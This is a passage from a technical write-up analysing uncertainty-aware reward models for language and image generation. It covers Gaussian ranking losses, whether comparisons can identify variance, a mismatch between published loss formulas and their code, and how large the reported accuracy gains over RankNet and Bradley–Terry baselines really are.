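Suppose many people vote on this pair and 73 percent choose the answer with the higher mean. The upward and downward pushes on the standard deviations then cancel, since 0.73 × 0.10 and 0.27 × 0.27 are both about 0.07. The pushes on the means cancel too. The means and standard deviations stop changing once the predicted probability equals the vote share. A smaller margin between the means with no variance would give the same probability, so votes on one pair don't determine how large the variance should be.

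The model assigns a variance to each output rather than to each pair, so an output's variance affects every comparison in which it appears. Suppose a photograph has a standard deviation of 2 because people disagree about it, and a blurred picture that everyone ranks below it also has a standard deviation of 2. If their means are 5 apart, RankNet would predict a 99.3 percent chance that the photograph is preferred, but PURM predicts 93 percent. To get back to 99.3 percent, training has to move the means more than 8 apart or reduce the variance. Contested comparisons can therefore increase the spread of the means, and easy comparisons can remove variance that the contested ones had justified.

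### When the network can fit every label

The gradient argument explains only why variance grows on pairs that the means order wrongly, and a large network trained for long enough orders very few of its training pairs wrongly. If it memorizes a set of pairs with one vote each, it gives the labelled winner the higher mean in every pair. The gradient from each pair then reduces the standard deviations, and the loss falls towards zero as the margins grow and the variances shrink. The model ends up as overconfident as it would with the RankNet loss.

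The predicted variance shrinks toward zero wherever the network fits the labels. The network may fail to fit them because the same pair appears with conflicting votes, similar pairs that it can't tell apart have conflicting labels, or training stops early. The usual practice of training for one pass through the data is therefore even more important here than for an ordinary reward model.

A reward model can also fail to fit labels that annotators agree on. Suppose a dataset contains many pairs of mathematical proofs, one correct and one with a subtle error, and expert annotators always choose the correct one. A small reward model that can't find the errors will order about half of these pairs wrongly. The labels that contradict its ordering push the variance up just as they would if the experts had split evenly, so the variance reflects both the model's limitations and the annotators' differences.

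### The published code minimizes a different loss

Sun and colleagues derive the loss −log P, where P is the average of σ(z) over the draws. The short implementation in their appendix instead computes −log σ(z) for each draw and then averages those losses. Taking the logarithm before the average removes the behaviour that the method depends on.

The function −log σ(z) is convex everywhere, so spreading z out always raises its average, whichever way the label goes. For the pair with means 2 apart and standard deviations of 2, the two formulas give:

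| | Log of the average, −log P | Average of the logs, as in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, label agrees with the means | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Loss, label contradicts them | 1.29 | 2.57 |
| Pull on the margin, label agrees | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Pull on the margin, label contradicts | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Push on each log standard deviation, label agrees | 0.10 downwards | 0.40 downwards |
| Push on each log standard deviation, label contradicts | 0.27 upwards | 0.40 downwards |

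In the code's version, the loss on a contrary label is 2.57, compared with 2.13 under the RankNet loss. Variance adds 0.44 to the loss whether the label agrees with the model's ranking or contradicts it, so training on any label reduces the variance. The loss is lowest at zero variance, even for a pair on which annotators split 7–3. The code amounts to the ordinary RankNet loss with random noise added to the margin, and the network controls the amount of noise.

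In practice, the standard deviations may not reach zero, because the push on the logarithm is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. When both standard deviations have fallen from 2 to 0.2, the push has dropped from 0.40 to about 0.004, so a training run can easily end with some variance left over. The push also depends on the margin: with standard deviations of 2, it is about 17 times as strong for a pair with equal means as for a pair with means 8 apart. Taken pair by, pair, close calls therefore lose their variance fastest, which is the reverse of what a measure of disagreement should do. This pattern may be less clear in a trained model, because the outputs share the network's weights. Even so, a nonzero variance after this kind of training is not evidence that the labels justify it.

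Sun and colleagues report that their measure of uncertainty rises when they corrupt more of the labels. However, that measure is the overlap between an answer's distribution and those of other answers, which also rises when the means move closer together.

The same ambiguity has carried over to other projects. Ma and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both write their loss as −log P. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) say that *R²LR*, their reward model for image editing, keeps the ranking loss of Wu and colleagues' EditReward, but their equation is the average of the logs. Anyone using one of these codebases can check which loss it computes by entering a preferred output with mean 1 and a rejected output with mean 3, both with standard deviation 2. The result will be about 1.29 if the code takes the log of the average and about 2.57 if it takes the average of the logs.

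### Practical choices

The pseudocode above uses the log of the average. With this loss, using very few draws adds noise and also brings back part of the unwanted pressure towards zero variance, because with only one draw there is nothing to average and the two losses are identical. In the worked example, the estimated probability has a standard error of about 0.10 with ten draws and 0.01 with 1,000. A thousand draws, or the closed approximation, avoids this pressure.

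A standard deviation must be positive, but the network's raw output can be any number. Sun and colleagues take the exponential of the output, which guarantees a positive result but grows quickly, so raw outputs of 2 and 3 become standard deviations of 7.4 and 20. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), turns the same outputs into 2.1 and 3.0, so one bad update does less harm. Developers also need to treat the output consistently as either a log standard deviation or a log variance, because a raw output of 2 means a standard deviation of 7.4 in the first case and 2.7 in the second.

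Squaring standard deviations in the 16-bit format float16 can cause overflow or underflow. The largest float16 number is 65,504, so squaring a standard deviation of 256 produces infinity. If both standard deviations fall below about 0.0002, their squares round to zero, where the gradient of the square root is infinite. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has a much wider range but keeps fewer digits, so its values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. HPSv3 scores fall in this range. Ma and colleagues report averages of 10.55 for Kolors and 10.43 for FLUX.1-dev, two leading image generators, and these averages are only about two steps apart. Computing the final layer and the loss in 32-bit arithmetic adds little overhead and prevents most of these problems.

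The PURM code also normally fails when a batch holds more than one pair, because it multiplies a list of 1,000 draws by a list with one standard deviation per pair. Larger batches need a separate column of draws for each pair.

With the log of the average, the variance can also blow up. An infinite standard deviation predicts 50 percent for every pair and limits the loss on any label to 0.69, so a network that is still guessing can lower its loss by increasing the variance. If both standard deviations reach 10 while the means are 2 apart, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is only 0.05 or 0.06 in size, depending on the label. The means then change slowly, and the wrongly ordered pairs that caused the growth stay wrong for longer. A developer can start the standard deviations at a small value, limit their range, or train the means alone for a while before letting the variance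 change. Recording the distribution of standard deviations throughout training also helps, because the average loss can look normal while they collapse or grow.

### Models that score several qualities

An edited image can follow its instruction faithfully and still look wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore had EditReward predict two normal distributions per image, one for instruction following and one for visual quality. A ranking loss needs one score per image, so they tried taking the lower of the two means, averaging them and adding them. They also compared a shared output head with a separate head for each distribution. The table gives the accuracy of four versions on three tests of image-editing judgments. All four used the Gaussian ranking loss and the same 7-billion-parameter model.

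| Heads | Rule for the means | GenAI-Bench | AURORA-Bench | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Average | 64.0% | 59.5% | 36.8% |
| Separate | Lower of the two | 60.0% | 57.3% | 36.6% |
| Separate | Sum | 59.6% | 55.2% | 37.6% |
| Shared | Average | 60.2% | 56.8% | 36.8% |

Wu and colleagues chose separate heads and averaged their means. Taking the lower mean is a real alternative, because it prevents a beautiful picture that ignores the instruction from scoring well on its looks. Averaging and summing hardly differ, because the sum is twice the average and the final layer can cancel that factor by halving its weights. The 4.3-point gap between them on GenAI-Bench must therefore come from the course of training or from chance, which suggests that the other gaps of about 4 points also deserve little confidence.

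A less obvious drawback of the average is that the loss depends on the two means only through their sum, so each training pair pushes both by the same amount. If an edit wins because it looks better, training also raises its score for instruction following. The annotators rated the two qualities separately, but under this loss their ratings affect only which edit wins.

Huang and colleagues extend the design to four qualities. Their task is to edit a source image to match both an instruction and a reference image, for example by replacing a pot with the board game shown in the reference. Their model scores consistency with the reference, adherence to the instruction, preservation of the rest of the source image, and visual quality. It outputs a mean and a log standard deviation for all four qualities in a single pass, using a separate prompt token for each.

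To rank two edits, the model averages the four means and, separately, the four log standard deviations. Averaging the logarithms amounts to taking the geometric mean of the standard deviations. If four independent scores each have a standard deviation of 2, their average has a standard deviation of 1, but this rule gives 2, which would be right only if the four errors were perfectly correlated. One very small standard deviation can also lower the result sharply. Changing one of the four from 2 to 0.01 reduces the combined figure from 2 to 0.53, even though the other three scores are as uncertain as before. With the formula for independent scores, the figure would fall only from 1 to 0.87.

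Huang and colleagues partly address the problem of identical pushes by adding a second term to the loss. When two edits have equal labels on one quality, such as preservation of the background, the term penalises any difference between their predicted means on that quality. This reduces the undeserved boost that the overall winner gets on a quality where the two are level. A baseline trained on the same labels without this term ordered 75.1 percent of pairs correctly, averaged over the four qualities and excluding human ties. It had learned only from overall preferences, so an edit that is better on one quality must often be better on the others too. Adding the term raised the figure to 77.2 percent, and the share of pairs with every untied quality in the right order rose from 53.8 to 57.7 percent.

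The weight of each tie depends on the estimated reliability of its two labels, which is calculated without the reward model's standard deviations. Most of the labels came from a vision-language model that rated edits from 0 to 5. Huang and colleagues used 20,000 human-scored edits to fit a separate statistical model, which treats each automatic rating as either informative but biased or a guess. It estimates the probability of a guess from the rating model's token probabilities and the wording of the instruction. On held-out edits, the automatic ratings with the lowest estimated reliability were off by 1.78 points on average, and those with the highest were off by 0.64. This result, which Huang and colleagues obtained before training the reward model, is direct evidence that the reliability estimates help predict label errors.

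Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, went back to a single distribution per edited image. They kept the HPSv3 ranking formula and also trained the network to write critiques of the images, using 200,000 examples from GPT-5. Ranking made up 30 percent of the combined loss and critique writing 70 percent. Accuracy on an image-editing benchmark rose from 79.2 percent with ranking alone to 85.1 percent. Both versions used Gaussian scores, so the improvement came from the critiques.

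These image models usually score images without using the standard deviation. The example code for HPSv3 uses only the mean as the image's score, and Huang and colleagues reward an image editor with the plain average of the four means. In both cases, the variance can affect the final scores only by influencing the means during training.

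## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about the variance

Suppose a reward model gives two answers scores whose means are 1 apart, with zero variance. It predicts that 73 percent of annotators will prefer the answer with the higher mean. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 2, it also predicts 73 percent, and a tiny adjustment to the means makes the match exact. A developer would read both scores as certain in the first case and very uncertain in the second. No number of votes on one pair can determine the variance uniquely, so statisticians would say it is not identifiable from those votes.

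### The missing scale

In Thurstone's form of the model, the problem extends to the whole dataset. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number c changes no prediction, since c cancels:

Φ((cμ₁ − cμ₂) / √(c²s₁² + c²s₂²)) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

A standard deviation of 2 therefore has no meaning on its own. This change preserves ratios, so one output could still have twice the standard deviation of another. But annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, which allows a different c for each prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point this out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* for a related model in which each prompt has its own noise level. A rule such as "ignore answers with a standard deviation above 1" could then treat two prompts differently without any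 basis in the labels.

The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem because its noise has a fixed size. PURM has the same fixed noise because it uses the sigmoid, so in theory the labels determine the scale. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 2, doubling the means and standard deviations raises PURM's predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.75, while the Thurstone model's stays at 0.76.

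In practice they hardly do. PURM behaves roughly like Thurstone's model with an extra variance of 8/π per comparison, or 4/π per output. Multiplying the means by c and these enlarged variances by c² therefore leaves the predictions almost unchanged. Each output's new variance is:

new s² = c²(s² + 4/π) − 4/π

Setting c to 2 in an ordinary reward model with no variance doubles every margin and raises every standard deviation to 1.95. This applies the example at the start of this section to all the data. The two models' predictions never differ by more than about 1.3 percentage points. The gap is widest near an original margin of 3, where the original model predicts 95.3 percent and the rescaled model predicts 96.5 percent. Telling these predictions apart would take more than a thousand votes on one pair, even if the margin were already known.

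Sun and colleagues noticed that the size of a variance matters only relative to the gap between means. Their overlap measure, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, takes this into account:

overlap = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

Multiplying all means and standard deviations by c leaves the overlap unchanged, so using the overlap removes the ambiguity in Thurstone's form. It does not help with the pair at the start, where both versions predict the same votes. The overlap is 0.88 for means 2 apart and standard deviations of 2, but practically zero for means 1 apart and standard deviations close to zero.

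### What a third output adds

Comparisons reveal more about variance when the same output appears in several of them. Suppose A is a short, correct answer, B is a long answer that some people like and others can't stand, and C is a short answer with an obvious mistake. Let their mean rewards be 2, 1 and 0, and let B's reward have a standard deviation of 3 while the other two have no variance. The table compares PURM's predictions with those of two Bradley–Terry models fitted to them.

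| Pair | PURM | Bradley–Terry fitted to A–B and B–C | Bradley–Terry fitted to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| B preferred to C | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| A preferred to C | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Bradley–Terry margins add up along a chain. If the share preferring A to B and the share preferring B to C are both 0.61, each margin is 0.46, so A is 0.92 above C and the share preferring A to C must be 0.72. In PURM, B's variance pulls only the comparisons that involve B toward 0.5, so the share preferring A to C can be higher than 0.72. No set of single scores can reproduce all three shares in that case, so the variance adds information that margins can't.

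However, the benefit of modeling the variance is small, even with such a large difference in variance. If all three pairs are equally common, the average loss is 0.567 when the model includes the variance and 0.578 with the best single scores. Both models rank A above B and B above C, so their ranking accuracy would be the same. It would take about 60 votes on each of the three pairs for the A–C result to differ from the Bradley–Terry prediction by two standard errors, and MultiPref has only four per pair.

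The pattern also does not determine how large B's variance is. Means of 4, 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1.95, 6.3 and 1.95 would give nearly the same three predictions. The votes show that B is much more variable than A and C, but not whether A and C are variable too.

The disagreement about B could also come from people's different tastes for length, since B is long and A and C are both short. These differences cancel when A is compared with C, but a model with independent variances can only represent the disagreement in comparisons with B as variance in B itself. If another long answer, D, were added, people might agree easily about B and D, but the model would predict a close vote because of B's variance.

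Counting unknowns gives a rough idea of how many comparisons are necessary. N answers to a prompt have N means and N standard deviations and form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Thurstone's form leaves the zero point and the scale free, so 2N − 2 numbers remain to be found. There are at least that many pairs only when N is 4 or more. PURM leaves only the zero point free, so 2N − 1 numbers remain and at least five answers are needed. These minimums assume that annotators compare every answer with every other and that enough of them vote to measure the share of votes in each pair exactly.

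### How often datasets repeat an output

Few datasets of chatbot answers compare each answer with many others. Khorasani and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, and report that most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of answers, so each of those answers is compared with only one other. PersonalLLM, another of the datasets Fang and colleagues used, has about eight answers per prompt and therefore up to 28 pairs, but its votes come from ten reward models instead of people. Image datasets can have more comparisons per item, and each photograph in Talebi and colleagues' collection has 24.

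A neural network can partly make up for a lack of repeated comparisons by pooling data from similar answers. If long answers to thousands of prompts produce more evenly split votes than their average quality would suggest, the network may learn to give long answers a larger variance. The labels then determine the variance only under the assumption that answers the network represents similarly also have similar means and variances.

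Fang and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they knew every mean and standard deviation. They used 10,000 training comparisons, with several simulated votes on each. A small network trained only on the comparisons recovered the means and standard deviations less well than one trained with extra labels on individual outputs. On HelpSteer2, where nobody knows the true values, their comparison-only model predicted means and standard deviations that were strongly correlated, and adding the extra labels weakened the correlation.

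Fang and colleagues take that correlation as a sign that the comparison-only model failed to separate quality from uncertainty. The ambiguity they proved can't be the cause, though, because multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same number doesn't change the correlation between them. Scaling factors that differ between prompts could produce it, as could sparse data. The correlation could also be real, for example if people agree more about bad answers than good ones.

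### Using preference strength or annotator identity

Grades of preference can supply the missing scale if a developer is willing to say what the grades mean. Khorasani and colleagues work with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generating model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their version, a stronger stated preference requires a larger gap in reward, and each prompt has a noise scale q:

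comparison score = (reward difference − required gap) / q

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C with equal strength, so that each pair has a required gap of 1. If we add the scores for A–B and B–C and subtract the score for A–C, the rewards cancel and leave (−1 − 1 + 1)/q, or −1/q, so the three scores determine q. If the required gap for A–C were 2, the gaps would cancel too, and q would remain unknown. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, q is identifiable unless we can assign each answer a number so that the required gap for every compared pair equals the difference between its two numbers. This is always possible with a single pair, so one comparison never determines q.

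The theorem assumes that the comparison scores are known exactly, but real annotators supply only a choice and a grade. It also assumes that the required gaps are known, but in practice the developer chooses them. Most of the prompts Khorasani and colleagues used had only one pair, so they trained one small network to predict q from features of the prompt instead of estimating it separately for each one. They kept the network's output between 0.5 and 2 and fixed its geometric mean at 1. They caution that the resulting q may reflect errors in the models they used to estimate it, as well as uncertainty among annotators.

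Another option is to let the noise vary by annotator. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward difference by a number that depends on information about the person, such as age or expertise. The number is large for a careful annotator and near zero for a careless one. Doubling everyone's number and halving all rewards would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so they fix part of the formula for this number in advance. The learned part must not be able to reproduce the fixed part. If the fixed part is a constant and the learned part contains its own constant, the doubling becomes possible again. This approach estimates how reliable people are, which is useful for noisy labels, but it doesn't show which answers they disagree about.

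### Two quality thresholds

Asking about each output on its own is a more direct remedy. Fang and colleagues' anchor method uses two fixed quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which divide outputs into poor, fair and good. Write q₁ for the probability that someone places an output above the lower threshold and q₂ for the probability that they place it above the upper one. Under the normal model:

q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁) / s) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂) / s)

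These are two equations with two unknowns. With z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), the solution is:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s z₁

Unlike a vote share, this distinguishes the dull photographs from the answers about disciplining a pet. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 2.3 percent of people call a photograph poor, 2.3 percent call it good and the rest call it fair, then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −2, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If 31 percent call an answer about the pet poor and 31 percent call it good, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so the mean is again 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

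The thresholds are the same for all prompts, so they also fix the zero point and the unit of the scale. This makes scores for a recipe and a tax answer comparable if "good" means the same thing for both. If the thresholds are too close together, the two labels are nearly redundant, and if they are too extreme, almost every output falls on the same side.

For training, Fang and colleagues add a term to the comparison loss:

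loss = comparison loss + λ × anchor loss

The comparison loss is the soft-label loss in Thurstone's form. The anchor loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave the output's actual band, which is 1 − q₁ for poor, q₁ − q₂ for fair and q₂ for good. λ is 0.1 for the language models. In the proof, the anchor labels are enough to determine both the mean and the variance, and the comparisons only make the estimates more precise.

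Existing preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them in two ways. In the first, they took scores from a published reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B. In the second, they had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, grade each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, then combined the grades with fixed weights. They labeled answers with scores in the bottom quarter "poor" and those in the top quarter "good". The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for Gaussian reward models built on Llama models of three sizes, with and without anchors.

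| Comparisons and model size | No anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref, 3B | 73.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
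| HelpSteer3, 3B | 78.7% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Anchors helped in most of these runs, and the benefit was largest for models that had learned little from the comparisons. Fang and colleagues also report better results in best-of-n selection and policy training. With a 1-billion-parameter model, half the anchor labels were enough to beat nearly all the baselines on RewardBench.

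### Variance or extra information about quality

These gains probably do not come from identifying the variance. RewardBench accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher mean, so a better variance can improve it only by changing how the means develop during training. Anchor labels, by contrast, train the model directly on whether a strong outside judge rates an answer as good. The Skywork model ranks 93.1 percent of RewardBench pairs correctly, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 86.1 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 81.7 percent. A small model rises from 48.1 percent, which is worse than guessing, to 67.0 percent with Skywork's labels, and the simplest explanation is that it has learned some of Skywork's judgment.

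A more accurate outside judge did not always produce better results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the weakest of the three judges, but its labels often worked better than those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and one model trained on them reached 83.1 percent, slightly above Flash itself. Gains were much smaller on PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, where Skywork anchors changed accuracy by −1.4 to +2.7 points across the eight settings in the table.

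A fair control would give the same poor, fair and good labels to a Bradley–Terry model. That model can use the labels without a variance output, for example by treating σ(r − τ₁) and σ(r − τ₂) as the probabilities of passing the two thresholds. Fang and colleagues report no such control, and their Bradley–Terry models learned from the comparisons alone. Their experiments therefore show that the full method helps, but not how much of the benefit depends on the variance.

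The anchor labels also differ from those in the proof. Finding the standard deviation of the answer about the pet requires knowing what share of people would call it poor, fair or good. An outside model supplies only one score, and so one band, for each answer. If a network could predict that band perfectly, the anchor loss would push the standard deviation towards zero, no matter how much people disagreed. The anchors give the variance a definite value, but much of that value may reflect how hard it is to predict Skywork's or DeepSeek's scores. The artificial data avoided this problem because Fang and colleagues drew its anchor labels at random from each output's true distribution. Collecting the three-way judgment from several people per answer would match the proof better but cost more.

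### Learning the variance from ratings

A full rating scale carries the same kind of information as the thresholds, with more levels. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained their model, URM, on HelpSteer2's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. URM predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each quality, and a weighted sum of the predicted qualities gives the final reward. For a rating R, the likelihood version minimizes the following loss, apart from a constant:

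loss = log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

The second term is large when the standard deviation is too small, and the first is large when it is too big. The average loss is lowest when μ is the average rating and s² is the average squared distance from it. If similar answers get ratings of 2 and 4 equally often, the best values are a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If they all get a 3, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero.

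Whether the standard deviation s measures human disagreement depends on whether the training data keep each person's rating. HelpSteer2's original release combines the ratings for each answer, so a model trained on it gets no examples of two people rating the same answer differently. Its s mostly measures how far the combined rating tends to be from the prediction, which includes the model's mistakes. Training on the individual ratings would bring s closer to measuring label uncertainty.

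Lou and colleagues also tried a loss that draws a score from the predicted distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and penalises its squared distance from the rating R. They show that the expected loss is (μ − R)² + s², so every example pushes the standard deviation down, as in the PURM code that averages the logs. They report standard deviations of around 0.01 late in training. The table shows RewardBench scores for URM models initialized from two existing reward models.

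| Version | From Skywork | From Fsfairx |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Single score per quality | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Mean and variance, likelihood loss | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| Mean and variance, sampled squared error | 92.9 | 89.9 |

The likelihood version, which learned a meaningful variance, ranked answers slightly worse than the version with no variance, and the squared-error version, whose variance collapsed, did best. Lou and colleagues suggest that the noise in the drawn scores made training more robust. Weight averaging may also explain part of the lead, because they averaged the weights of two training runs for the squared-error version but not for the likelihood version. They used the likelihood version wherever they needed an uncertainty estimate. Ratings can therefore make the variance identifiable without improving the ranking.

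### Tying the variance to conflicting labels

A developer who has a direct measure of conflict can train the variance to follow it. Shao, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncertainty as Remedy* for a short-video recommender at the Chinese company Kuaishou. Their model ranks videos using eight predictions of what a user will do, including clicking, watching for a long time, liking and sharing. These predictions often conflict. For example, a sensational video might rank first for clicks and twentieth for likes.

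The ranker gives each video a mean and a variance and learns the order under each signal with Thurstone's form of the loss. Shao and colleagues measure a video's conflict as the standard deviation of its rank across the signals. They then select pairs in which video i has clearly more conflict than video j and add an auxiliary loss:

auxiliary loss = −log σ(sᵢ² − sⱼ²)

The auxiliary loss is the RankNet loss with variances in place of scores. It trains the model on which of two videos should have the larger variance, but not on how large either should be. A penalty, log(1 + sᵢ² + sⱼ²), keeps the variances from growing without limit. In Thurstone's form, the penalty alone would favour shrinking all means and standard deviations by the same factor, since this leaves the ranking loss unchanged. The auxiliary loss counteracts this by rewarding larger gaps between variances. The final scale therefore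 depends partly on the weights the developer chooses, here 0.02 for the penalty and 0.1 for the auxiliary loss.

Shao and colleagues found that ranking was best when the auxiliary term had a weight of 0.1, and worse without the term. They also use the variances to give contested pairs more weight in training, whereas the usual practice is to drop or down-weight them. They argue that consistent pairs are easy and would otherwise dominate.

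One check of the variances used questionnaires in which users said how satisfied they were. For each pair of videos, it measured the gap between the preference label from the questionnaire and the average label from the eight signals. Across 3 million samples, this gap had a correlation of 0.65 with the sum of the two predicted variances. Some of that correlation follows from how the gap is defined. When the signals split evenly, their average is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 whichever video the user preferred. When the signals all agree with the questionnaire, the gap is zero. A variance trained to track disagreement among the signals will therefore tend to track the gap too, even if it contains no other information about what users want.

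A reward model could use the same auxiliary loss if its dataset included several people's ratings of each answer, with the spread of those ratings as the measure of conflict. Votes on pairs of answers are less suitable, because an even split can result from either disagreement or indifference.

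## Whether the uncertainty-aware loss beats RankNet

A fair test of the uncertainty-aware ranking loss trains two reward models with the same comparisons, network and settings, changing only the loss. Ma and colleagues came close to this with images for HPSv3, as did Sun and colleagues with chatbot answers for PURM. Fang and colleagues tested the related Thurstone form. Most of the results are ranking accuracies, which the variance can affect only by changing the means, for instance by reducing the influence of a careless label during training.

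### The HPSv3 comparison

For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on 1.5 million image comparisons, once with each loss. Each run updated all of the model's weights over two passes through the data. They then measured how often each model picked the preferred image on four test sets.

| Test set | RankNet | Uncertainty-aware | Gain in points | Test pairs needed for the gain to reach two standard errors |
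|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.1% | 66.8% | 0.7 | 8,200 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 72.8% | 2.2 | 800 |
| HPDv2 | 85.3% | 85.4% | 0.1 | 400,000 |
| HPDv3 | 76.3% | 76.9% | 0.6 | 11,000 |

The last column shows how large each test set would have to be before the gain stood out from the luck of which pairs it happened to contain. Both models judge the same pairs, so the difference between them depends only on pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If such pairs make up a share d of the n test pairs, the standard error of the difference is roughly:

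standard error ≈ √(d / n)

The column assumes that the two models disagree on 10 percent of pairs (d = 10 percent). The standard error is then 1.4 points with 500 test pairs and 0.45 points with 5,000. If d is 20 percent, every number in the column doubles. The Pick-a-Pic gain could be detected on a test set of ordinary size, but the HPDv2 gain is effectively zero.

Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs, because the order of the examples and the starting weights of the new layers are random. Ma and colleagues give one accuracy per loss on each test set and don't report the spread over repeated runs. That spread can be large. The averaging and summing versions of EditReward, which should have behaved almost identically, finished 4.3 points apart on a test of about 900 pairs, a bigger difference than any gain in the table.

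All four gains are positive, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same two trained models produced all four rows. A single lucky run could have raised every number in the uncertainty-aware column.

Ma and colleagues call the Pick-a-Pic result a "significant 2.88% increase", but their table shows an increase of 2.2 percentage points, or 3.1 percent in relative terms. Rounding can't explain the difference, because any unrounded accuracies that match the table would give a relative increase of at least 2.97 percent. They also call the increase "significant" without citing a statistical test.

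Model size and training data affected accuracy much more than the choice of loss. With the uncertainty-aware loss, moving from the 2-billion to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL raised accuracy by 4.6 to 10.6 points, depending on the test set. Training on ImageReward's comparisons alone, instead of the full mixture, lowered accuracy on HPDv3 by 13.5 points. The smaller model has no RankNet counterpart, so the two losses are compared only at 7 billion parameters.

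### What the pattern of gains suggests

The uncertainty-aware loss should help most where labels are inconsistent, but the 0.95 confidence threshold for new pairs and the filtering of HPDv2 removed much of the inconsistency before training, so the experiment is a weak test of the loss. A small gain on filtered data does not rule out a larger one on the raw votes, which Ma and colleagues collected from 9 to 19 people per pair.

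The training set did contain some unfiltered data, in random subsets of 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, where the labels are users' own choices, and 120,000 pairs from ImageReward. These two datasets also had the largest test gains, as we would expect if the loss reduces the damage from noisy labels.

Four numbers are weak evidence for that explanation, though. The gain on HPDv3, whose training pairs went through the strictest filter, was 0.6 points, close to the 0.7 points on ImageReward. The pattern therefore depends almost entirely on Pick-a-Pic. That dataset also supplied nearly three times as many random pairs as ImageReward, so the effect of noise can't be separated from the effect of the amount of data.

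HPSv3's score of 72.8 percent on the Pick-a-Pic test looks unusual beside other results. PickScore, an older and much smaller model trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored 70.5 percent. The HPSv3 design scored 70.6 percent when trained on Pick-a-Pic alone, and the RankNet version scored 70.6 percent with the full mixture. So neither the new design nor the additional data helped much by itself, but together they added 2.2 points. Perhaps the loss helps the network combine sources with different kinds of label noise. The final run may also have scored high by chance, and repeating both runs a few times would show which explanation is right.

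The second pass through the data might also explain the gap, because it gives an ordinary reward model more chance to memorize single-vote labels. If the uncertainty-aware loss mainly slows memorization, RankNet might catch up with one pass or a lower learning rate, without added complexity.

### PURM on RewardBench

The comparison for chatbot answers is similar in size and has similar gaps. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 2,000 steps on four public preference datasets covering general chat, helpfulness and safety. They trained one version with the Bradley–Terry loss (another name for the RankNet loss) and one with PURM's loss. They also trained five Bradley–Terry models separately and averaged their scores.

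The table gives RewardBench accuracy and log loss. Log loss is the average negative log of the probability a model gave to the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Category | Bradley–Terry accuracy | PURM accuracy | Five-model average, accuracy | Bradley–Terry log loss | PURM log loss | Five-model average, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 0.179 | 0.151 | 0.166 |
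| Chat Hard | 48.8% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 1.040 | 1.020 | 1.027 |
| Safety | 75.3% | 76.8% | 78.6% | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.474 |
| Reasoning | 94.0% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 0.382 | 0.354 | 0.357 |
| Overall | 82.9% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 0.492 | 0.468 | 0.466 |

PURM beat the single Bradley–Terry model in every category and on both measures. It gained 1.3 points overall and came within 0.6 points of the five-model average, which takes five times as much compute to train and run. PURM adds only a few thousand weights, so the result is attractive if it holds up.

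Some of these gains come from only a few test pairs. The unrounded accuracies are consistent with 358 test pairs for Chat and 456 for Chat Hard. If those sizes are right, PURM ranked 345 Chat pairs correctly and the Bradley–Terry model ranked 339. On Chat Hard, PURM ranked 229 correctly and the Bradley–Terry model 222.5, where the half is presumably a tie. If the models disagree on 10 percent of pairs, an overall gain of 1.3 points needs about 2,400 test pairs to reach two standard errors.

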